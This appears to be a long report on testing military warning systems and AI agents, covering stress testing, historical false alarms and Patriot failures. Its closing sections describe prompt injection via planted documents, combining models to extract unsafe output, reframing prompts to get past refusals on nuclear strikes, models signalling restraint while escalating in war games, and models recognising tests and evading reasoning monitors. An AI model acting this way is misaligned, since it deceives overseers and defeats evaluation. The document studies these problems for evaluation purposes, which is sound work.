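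1. Run 1,000 attacks drawn with their assumed probabilities.
2. Keep the 100 with the lowest ratios and note the highest ratio among them, say 6.
3. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, and alter each copy slightly at random, for example by changing the wind, without letting its ratio rise above 6.
4. Again keep the 100 with the lowest ratios, and repeat until enough of the runs are missed attacks.

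Each round multiplies the probability by one tenth. If the ratio reaches 1 after four rounds, the failure rate is about (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The random changes must follow the assumed probabilities, so that the copies do not drift into weather that almost never happens. In the ideal case, an error of 10 per cent takes about 14,400 runs. In practice it takes more, because the altered copies resemble each other.

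Splitting's advantage over plain sampling grows as failures get rarer. According to *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), the relative variance of splitting grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of failure, while that of plain sampling grows with 1/*p*. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million would multiply the relative variance of plain sampling by 10,000 but only double that of splitting. However, splitting works poorly when failures come without warning. If the detector's software crashes on one unusual combination of readings, the signal may be strong until the crash, and the runs with the weakest signals will lead the search away from that combination.

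### Stress-testing an aircraft collision avoidance system

The best-documented use of such a search is for ACAS X, a system designed to replace the older TCAS. It warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

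Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. In an aircraft simulation, the simulator moves the aircraft forward one second at a time, normally using random numbers to decide what the pilots do. The search program chooses those numbers instead. It gets a large reward if the aircraft nearly collide, and otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between them. It also loses points for improbable manoeuvres, because almost any system will fail if a pilot suddenly swerves into another aircraft. Over a few thousand attempts, it concentrates on the choices that have scored best.

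The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. Plain sampling found none in the same computing time. Often the two aircraft crossed in altitude just after the warning, before the pilots had reacted, so the instructions brought them closer together. The team also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction and flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

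The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the search then looked for the worst that could plausibly follow. If the search found nothing in an encounter, the team could not tell whether the aircraft were safe or the search had missed something. To estimate failure rates, the developers ran ordinary simulations on a very large scale. In one set of 75 million encounters, near-collisions were 17 per cent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. In another set, ACAS X gave about half as many alerts as TCAS.

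Lee and colleagues also ran the two systems side by side to find encounters in which only one failed. They examined the ten highest-scoring flight paths from each of 2,700 encounters. In 28 of those paths, only ACAS X led to a near-collision. When they reversed the search, they found 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X avoids unnecessary alerts partly by waiting longer to issue them, which sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. An armed force could use the same kind of search to find simulated attacks that an old version of a detector catches but a new version misses.

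All these results depend on assumptions about how people fly. In the stress tests, the sensors had no noise, and every pilot obeyed the first instruction perfectly after five seconds. The simulator also left out the earlier warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so sudden manoeuvres were probably even rarer than assumed. The probabilities of ordinary manoeuvres in the two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model based on extensive radar data from across American airspace.

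Aircraft collisions are rare, but aircraft pass each other every day, so engineers can measure how pilots normally fly. Military testers have no comparable data for most rare events. Nerve agent attacks, for example, happen too rarely for testers to learn how attackers choose the weather. Attackers also look for weaknesses, so a condition that testers gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 may become the most likely one if the system performs badly in it.

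For attacks, the failure rate in the worst conditions an opponent could create is more useful than an average. Stress testing can still help find those conditions. Testers can penalize events for being expensive or difficult for the attacker, instead of for being improbable. Intelligence analysts would have to estimate that expense and difficulty, but they probably know more about an opponent's equipment than about the weather it would choose to attack in.

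### How many alarms are real

Even accurate detection and false alarm rates do not tell the base commander what an alarm means. At its assumed rates, the chemical detector gives about 5.3 false alarms a year. With one attack in 50 years, it gives 0.95/50 = 0.019 true ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.019 / (0.019 + 5.256) = 0.0036,

or roughly one in 280.

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from one in 280 to about one in 264. Cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would raise it to about one in 29. One real alarm in 280 may still be acceptable if soldiers respond by putting on masks, since doing so five times a year is a small burden compared with the harm from a nerve agent attack. It would not be acceptable if each alarm triggered a retaliatory strike.

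The share of alarms that are real also depends on how likely an attack is. If intelligence suggests a 10 per cent chance of an attack this month, the detector can be expected to give 0.095 true alarms and 0.44 false ones. Nearly one alarm in five is then real, although the detector has not changed. The commander should therefore take an alarm more seriously during a crisis, provided the intelligence is sound.

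A second detector can help much more. If the alarm sounds only when both detectors react to the same sample, and their errors are independent, a false alarm will occur about once in 19,000 years. The detection rate will fall only from 95 to 90 per cent. But the errors are unlikely to be independent if the same exhaust fumes reach both detectors. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. If one false alarm in ten affected both detectors, a joint false alarm would occur about every two years. American missile warning reduces this risk by using two different kinds of sensor.

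### What quiet days can test

The false alarm rate is the easier of the two to test, because every day of operation provides evidence about it. If a detector ran for about 300,000 independent samples, or 208 days, without a false alarm, that would support the claim that its false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000. At the assumed rate, it would more probably give about three false alarms in that time. If it gave five in a year, the 95 per cent range for the yearly average would be about 1.6 to 11.7. Data from ten detectors on similar bases would narrow that range considerably.

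Minutes are not fully independent, since a truck idling outside the air inlet can cause twenty alarms in a row. Testers should count those as one incident. They should also cover at least one full year, because a summer with few alarms shows little about the effect of winter heating fumes.

Days without an attack provide no evidence about detection, however many there are. A detector with a broken sensor would have an excellent record on those days because it would never raise a false alarm. To support a detection rate above 95 per cent from real attacks alone, testers would need 59 attacks without a miss, which would take 2,950 years at one attack every 50 years.

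The same difference appears in flight tests of ACAS X. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the version for large aircraft flew across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation. Such flights can show how often the system gives unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic. In the scripted flight tests, crews flew aircraft towards each other, but only in a few arrangements that kept them safely apart. The developers had to rely on simulation for encounters in which the aircraft would have collided.

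An air force that tunes its detector on live data alone can therefore make it worse without noticing. Crews complain about false alarms, so engineers raise the level of agent that triggers the alarm, and the next year of data shows fewer false alarms. The detection rate also falls, but only simulated attacks or chamber tests could show by how much, so engineers should repeat those tests after every such change.

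Peacetime data may also be a poor guide to false alarms in a war, when smoke and dust fill the air. The detector might give five false alarms a year in peacetime and five an hour under bombardment, when the crew most needs to know which alarms are real. Testers can collect real data on false alarms in some battle conditions by burning fuel and setting off explosives near the detector on a test range, which is much easier than releasing nerve agent.

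## What happened when such systems met real events?

Warning and defence systems have sometimes failed in conditions that their tests did not include, and official inquiries have explained several of these failures. The best-documented ones happened between 1979 and 2003 in systems with rule-based software, so they cannot show how often a learned model would fail. But most of the faults lay in communication links, assumptions about how people would use the system or crew training, and a learned model depends on all of these too.

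### American missile warning, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the computers used to process real warnings, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The same false attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would direct a nuclear war, though the President was not on board. The alarm ended when officers found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

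Newspapers reported that someone had caused a false attack warning at NORAD by loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records of the alarms, calls this a distortion because NORAD was testing attack-simulation software that somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that months of testing had not reproduced the exact fault. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

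NORAD then built a separate $16 million test centre with a working copy of its warning computers. This was a good remedy because it kept test data away from the live system, whatever the original cause had been. Anyone who feeds simulated attacks to a system in service risks having them mistaken for real ones. During another test, an operator's mistake led a satellite ground station in Australia to transmit test data as real, although the test team noticed.

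A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some zeros to twos at random. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

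Duty officers decided within minutes that the warning was false. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the officers' three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to look for the fault. The false warnings came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

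No test could have predicted when the chip would fail, but testers could have corrupted a message on purpose and learned that nothing would stop it. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. Afterwards it added software that compared each outgoing message with the original data, installed a display of outgoing messages and stopped using blank attack warnings to check the lines. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. These changes dealt with the known faults, but in 1985 GAO found that false events had not stopped.

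Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the machine's error. They also asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of erroneous data. The officers were good at recognising the error, but the senators noted an air of confusion afterwards.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' control centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the launches were real. Chatham House, a London think tank, has pieced together his reasoning, mainly from interviews he gave later. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, which made him suspicious because he did not think the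 system could support such a high rating. No radar had confirmed the launches. He also doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base. He put the odds that the launches were real at 50/50 and reported a false alarm.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the probable cause of the false alarm. The satellite's designers had tried to prevent false alarms by having it watch the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. But near the autumn equinox, this angle allowed the Sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana to line up. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight toward the satellite from above most of the air that was supposed to absorb it.

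This fault would have been harder to find through testing than the American ones. Engineers could calculate the alignment for any date, but a simulator would have produced the alarm only if someone had thought to add high, mirror-like clouds. The satellites had entered service only about a year earlier, so there were few recordings of real autumn backgrounds. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same bases with another satellite from a very different angle, and engineers later added filters for such reflections. By 2000, Russia had more than 15 years of recordings of natural phenomena that could help engineers design new warning systems.

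### The clock error at Dhahran in 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of the US Army's mobile Patriot air and missile defence system was protecting the area but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

After Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer worked out where to look for it next, using the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact value in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer cut the number off after 24 binary digits. The error was tiny at first, but it grew for as long as the computer stayed on:

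| Hours since the last restart | Clock error | Error in where the radar looked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres |

After a battery had been on for about 20 hours, a Scud would be outside the area that its radar searched. The battery at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours.

Testers could have found this by leaving a Patriot on for a day and then feeding it a simulated Scud. They had no obvious reason to, because the designers had expected the Patriot to fight aircraft in Europe and move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles more than twice as fast as its original targets. The chemical detector's testers could make a similar mistake if they restarted its software before each of their 480 simulated attacks, because that would reset its clock each time.

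The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. American commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots, for fear that the recorders would shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February, Israeli data showed that the search area had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. Patriot lost its target at 50 per cent, which at the same rate would take 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the error to zero. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army later ran an endurance test to check for other faults of this kind.

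### Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts these among 11 engagements by American batteries. The other nine were against real ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of them successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot would therefore have scored excellently on a test that measured only how well it stopped enemy missiles.

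The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several faults combined. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The equipment that identified the aircraft as friendly had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery did not have the codes for a second identification signal, and some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at under ten seconds. If they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

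Allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign while some 60 Patriot batteries monitored the airspace. The Defense Science Board estimated that this created millions of opportunities for a mistake, so even a very rare error could lead to tragedy. The board was not surprised that the identification equipment had performed badly, since it had done so in many exercises, but was puzzled that nobody had shown enough resolve to fix it.

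According to Hawley, several operational tests had also revealed the classification errors, in which Patriot mistook one kind of target for another, but developers did not fully correct the fault and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate and never tested whether they could. The crews practised set drills and learned to trust the system. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

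The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that crews check their identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit show a warning for every kind of failure. The US Army rewrote much of Patriot's software and tried out a larger command team to replace the two people in a van who had made the firing decisions. When it tested these changes a few years later, attacks on friendly aircraft were "still all-too-frequent", Hawley reports. The crews had not been trained well enough, which also meant that testers could not separate the system's weaknesses from the crews'. Hawley's team came under enormous pressure to approve the software anyway, on the promise of later fixes. A weapon's managers have to produce a plan to correct equipment faults, but the evaluators could not demand one for faults in training.

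### Combat since 2024

Missile defences in Israel and Ukraine have faced hundreds of real ballistic missiles since 2024. These attacks should provide excellent evidence for checking simulators of regional defence, but the public figures are hard to interpret. Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, and the Israeli military said that it and its allies had intercepted 99 per cent. That figure combines slow drones with ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop. American officials also said that about half of Iran's ballistic missiles had failed on their own. If 60 of 300 weapons were ballistic missiles, and five of those were the only weapons to get through, the defence would have stopped 92 per cent of the ballistic missiles but more than 98 per cent of all the weapons.

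Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, and analysts using satellite images counted around 30 impacts at a single air base. Israel does not try to intercept missiles that it expects to land harmlessly, so outsiders cannot tell from a crater whether an interceptor missed or a commander decided not to fire one.

The performance of missile defences can change quickly, as it did in Ukraine. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 2025 that Russian missiles had begun to manoeuvre instead of following a normal ballistic path, which made them harder for Patriot to stop. A simulator validated against the old flight paths would not have revealed this problem. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles in an attack on 28 June 2025. In October, the Financial Times reported that the share of ballistic missiles intercepted had fallen from 37 per cent in August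 to 6 per cent in September. The new manoeuvres may explain much of the fall, but a shortage of interceptors or more attacks on undefended places would also reduce the share.

Some of this experience reaches developers. The same newspaper reported that Ukraine shares data on Patriot engagements with the Pentagon and the manufacturers, who use it for upgrades, though these often lag behind Russia's changes. Drones are so common in this war that they produce large amounts of training data. By the end of 2024, the Ukrainian organisation OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video that could be used to train models. The detailed results of missile intercepts mostly remain secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with the simulators' predictions.

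A weapon's success rate can remain in doubt even after a war ends. After the Gulf War, the US Army at first credited Patriot with stopping about 80 per cent of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia. Congressional auditors later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. For most engagements there was too little evidence to tell whether Patriot had succeeded, so it did not necessarily miss the rest. The unused data recorders would have helped to provide that evidence.

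### Testing the crew with the system

Fairly simple tests would have exposed Patriot's clock error and the weakness in NORAD's messages. Tests did reveal Patriot's classification errors, so a better simulator would not have saved the Tornado. Only the Soviet alarm needed conditions that were hard to foresee. In the other cases, the trouble was mostly that nobody ran the right test or that nobody acted on the result.

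People caught the errors of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but they had several minutes and either a second source of evidence or good reason to doubt the first. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute at most, little contact with other units and years of training to trust the machine. Testers therefore cannot assume that an operator will catch a system's mistakes. They have to test the operators and the system together, with the information, time and training that the operators would have in service. They also need several crews, because people differ. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague on the night of the 1983 false alarm, and a different officer might have accepted the warning.

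AI could weaken the check that worked best in June 1980, when officers compared NORAD's processed data with data directly from the sensors. If one model combines all the sensors into a single picture, or processes two supposedly independent sources, agreement between the sources means much less. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive. He also argues that exercises are crucial but not enough, because no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

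### What a good record proves

The officers who dismissed the false alarms were right, but so far they would also have been right if they had dismissed every alarm without looking. According to Hart and Goldwater, the American command posts held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections of possible threats to North America. Four events in that period led to a conference at the next level, with more senior officers, and none led to the final level, which would have included the President. This record is good evidence that crews can reject false warnings, but it is not evidence of whether they would recognise a real attack in time.

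Historical cases are also a biased sample, so nobody can calculate a reliable failure rate from the famous ones. An error that a duty officer corrects in ten seconds may leave no trace, unlike an alarm that sends bomber crews to their aircraft and leads to a Senate inquiry. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by faulty computers or communications equipment, and its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year. The absence of these minor errors makes the systems look worse than they were, but secrecy about serious alarms makes them look better. The Soviet alarm did not become public until the 1990s, and the National Security Archive revealed another American false alert, from 28 May 1980, only in 2012.

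Patriot's history gives some support to Paul Scharre's warning that a good peacetime record can lead operators to trust a system too much. Hawley found that Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question, although that success was in doubt. Scharre also cited self-driving cars in the debate that Breaking Defense reported. They drove well in some settings and then, without warning, hit concrete barriers and parked fire engines, even though their developers had abundant data from real roads.

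Petrov was careful partly because he knew the satellites had a poor record. They had been rushed into service, and he had spent weeks removing errors from the main computer. But a crew that expects false alarms may ignore a real one. Knowing which conditions a system's record covers is more useful to operators than general distrust. For the chemical detector, five years without an alarm beside a busy road would show how it responds to exhaust fumes, but not how it responds to nerve agent.

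## Can simulated crises test language models and AI agents?

The chemical detector either raises the alarm or doesn't, so testers can count its mistakes. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language, might respond to a missile warning with a summary, a question, a list of options or a refusal. An AI agent is a language model with tools, a memory and some freedom to decide how to carry out a task. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised to test it rigorously.

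The Department of Defense manual on operational tests of AI does not cover language models, although the department intends to update it when test procedures for them mature. The department's general policy on operational tests still applies, so testers have to assess agents without a manual for doing so.

### How an agent differs from a detector

Suppose a headquarters wants a crisis assistant, an agent that reads incoming reports, looks up whatever else it needs and drafts options for the commander. Testers give it a simulated crisis in which one radar reports three missiles, and it advises the commander to wait for a satellite to confirm the launch. Experts may agree that this is good advice, but testers who grade only the final answer would not notice if the assistant had reached it by misreading an old radar log.

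Small mistakes can also build up. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 99 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because an agent may correct an early mistake or base all its later steps on it.

The assistant may also give different advice when it receives the same reports twice. If it recommends something disastrous in one run out of 50, testers must run the same crisis 149 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. Testing an agent therefore requires repeated runs, which added little to the chemical detector's test, as well as a wider range of crises.

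Memory makes the runs harder to compare. An assistant that has kept notes for a month may behave differently from a newly installed one, so testers who clear its memory before every run could miss a fault that develops slowly, like the clock error at Dhahran. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that tracks ships for a naval force. At each change of watch, it passes on its inferences mixed with real observations, and the officer who takes over cannot tell them apart.

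Finally, an agent chooses some of its own inputs. If the assistant does worse when testers simulate jamming, the cause may be the jamming itself or the different databases the assistant consulted as a result. An opponent can also plant instructions in a document the agent is likely to read. Language models sometimes follow such instructions as if their users had written them.

### The assumptions behind existing tests

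Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions that these practices make about the system under test, and concluded that agents weaken all of them:

| What testers assume | Why it may not hold for an agent |
|---|---|
| They can sort the system's behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected |
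| They know the inputs when they design the test | The agent looks for information itself |
| The system's connections to other systems are fixed | It can gain new tools, databases and helper agents in service |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Early differences grow from step to step, and memory can link one run to the next |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | Its memory changes although the software does not |
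| The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents that work well alone produce plans that conflict |
| A human operator can supervise the system | It may work too fast, or change too much, for the operator to follow |

The study also separates three things that any case for fielding a system needs: a claim about what has to be true of the system, evidence that testers have observed, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim about the system in service. For the chemical detector, the claim might be that it catches 90 per cent of attacks on a particular base, and the evidence might be its results in several hundred simulated attacks. The argument would rest on the physics of gas clouds and on measurements with real chemical agent.

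Testers could write an equally clear claim about the crisis assistant and run just as many simulations. But they would struggle to explain why an assistant that is careful in simulated crises would also be careful in a real one. Richard and colleagues consider this argument the weak point for agents. A programme can therefore complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the assistant to behave the same way in service.

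This conclusion is persuasive, but it comes from reading documents rather than testing agents. The study infers most of the problems from the general properties of agents, and acknowledges that classified programmes may already have solved some of them. Some of the assumptions are also doubtful for other software. Patriot's operators could not supervise it properly in 2003, for example, although it contained no language model. The eight assumptions are most useful as a checklist for a test plan. Testers of an agent with no memory and a fixed list of sources could cross off several.

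### Narrower claims

According to Richard and colleagues, the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims if some fairly new methods mature. They set out ten such claims, including that an agent can be trusted in one stated role under stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already take this approach by listing the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A military crisis is harder to describe in advance, especially when an opponent is trying to create conditions that are not on the list.

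Another claim is that testers can recognise an unsafe course of action even when the final answer looks acceptable. To do this, they need a record of every step and someone to read it. A second language model can do some of the reading and act as a judge, but in the first comparison of such judges with expert ratings, none did well on every kind of task. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. The study recommends using such judges to explore and sort results, not to certify a system.

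Testers can make a stronger claim about an agent's actions if a separate program checks them before the agent carries them out. A program can enforce a rule that the crisis assistant may not send messages outside the headquarters, but a rule that it may not make the crisis worse is too imprecise for a program to enforce.

Testers can also claim that the results of repeated runs stay within a stated range. They need to know this range before claiming that one version of an agent is better than another. The study cites an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

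Agents that will work together also need to be tested together. One agent might plan supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance. Each plan might be sensible by itself, but the plans may not work together if they assume the troops will be in different places. Combining models can also create security problems. In an experiment the study cites, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

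Richard and colleagues left human supervision for later research, partly because studying it requires experiments with people, so none of the ten claims is that an officer would catch the agent's mistakes.

### Trials in simulated battle management

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments with human crews called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second experiment took place near Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six teams from industry and one from the Air Force watched crews match aircraft and weapons to targets, then wrote software to help them. Crews with the software competed against crews without it.

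The software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the crews without it took about 16 minutes to generate three, according to Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. He attributed this partly to the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

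The comparison measures how long it takes to produce options, but a commander needs to know how long it takes to reach a sound decision. If an officer needs two minutes to check each option, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to devise their three. The officer could stop at the first sound option, so the software would probably still save time if most of its options were sound. The article does not report how many of the software's or the crews' options were unusable. Software written in two weeks in 2025 is also weak evidence of the mistakes that current models make.

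Trials like this could also measure how well the crew supervises the software. Testers could add a few plausible but unworkable options to the software's list and count how many the crew rejects. Without such a check, a high approval rate could mean either that the options are good or that the crew has stopped reading them.

Weapon matching is fairly easy to score, because an expert can look up whether a sensor works through cloud. A broader plan is harder to score, because its quality depends on what the opponent does next. *AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) compared plans in 150 invented scenarios. The first side won 90 per cent of the time when the opponent picked one reply at random, and 82 per cent when the opponent could choose the best of eight. The players were simple programs, and the researchers say their results are not evidence about real decisions. Still,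 testers who try the crisis assistant against only a single scripted opponent will probably overrate its plans.

The same team found a basic fault in an earlier version of its test, which was meant to measure whether the way a scenario was framed affected the plans. The measured effect was exactly zero. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* that the program had stored the framing but never used it to generate the plans. The result could have been mistaken for evidence that the planner was immune to framing. Testers can avoid this mistake by checking that every condition they vary reaches the system.

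### Simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed recent crisis simulation is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Newer models have since replaced all three. In each turn, both players:

1. assessed the situation, their opponent and their own abilities;
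2. predicted the opponent's next move;
3. chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

The two models moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers to show which was more severe. Occasionally the simulator replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

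The models often reasoned about what their opponents believed, and sometimes signalled restraint while they prepared to escalate. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Payne found that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not stop the models from using them, although full-scale strategic attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence.

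Deadlines made a large difference. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. If deadlines had no effect, a split as sharp as GPT-5.2's would occur about 3 per cent of the time. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so deadlines may not fully explain the results. But GPT-5.2 seemed passive in the open-ended games and was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline, so testers who had used only open-ended crises would have badly misjudged it.

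The results fit two 2024 experiments that Payne summarises. In one, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the other, models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A newer test set, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), also covers proliferation and arms control.

The wording of a question can affect whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment on how the language of a prompt affects a model's choices. When the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused, Claude Sonnet in particular. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game between two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, that both wanted a resource called "oranium", all nine models took part.

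### From a game to advice

Games like these are good for disproving a general claim. If a developer says that a model never chooses nuclear weapons, one launch in one game is enough to show otherwise. But three hundred games without a launch would be evidence only of a low launch rate in similar games, and little evidence of what the model would do in a real crisis.

A launch in a game is also weak evidence that the model would recommend one to a real commander. In the oranium game, only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys Beta and wins the game, so a launch may show only that the model understood the rules. Payne's games were much richer, but each had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout. The models also played national leaders, whereas the crisis assistant would advise people who could ignore it.

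The games are still useful despite these limits. They show which conditions, such as a deadline, can change a model's behaviour, and testers can then vary those conditions when they test the assistant in its actual role. The refusals also matter, because a model that refuses to discuss a nuclear strike may look safe in a test, but staff who had planned to rely on it would lose a tool with twenty minutes left.

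Testers can score some qualities of advice without knowing the right decision. They can check whether the assistant mentions that only one radar detected the launch, whether it separates facts from guesses and whether it offers at least one way to gain time. They can also have a simulated general insist on a strike and see whether the assistant's account of the evidence changes. Testers could reject an assistant for a bad score alone, but a good score would not prove that its strategic judgment is sound.

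### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests are less informative if the model knows it is being tested. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader will score or reward the answer. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised a test in 41.1 per cent of samples when the model was set to reason at length.

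OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz (2026) relays its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it showed more signs of recognising a test. In some tests it was also better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean a decline, because the tests are becoming more misleading. That is plausible, but the scores alone cannot show it, because a model may recognise a test and still answer as it normally would.

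If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers could underestimate how often it will fail in real use. Suppose a model gives reckless advice in 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 41 per cent of the tests, testers will measure a failure rate of about 6 per cent. If it recognises all of them, they will measure zero. Reading the model's reasoning will not fully solve the problem, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. In an update to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

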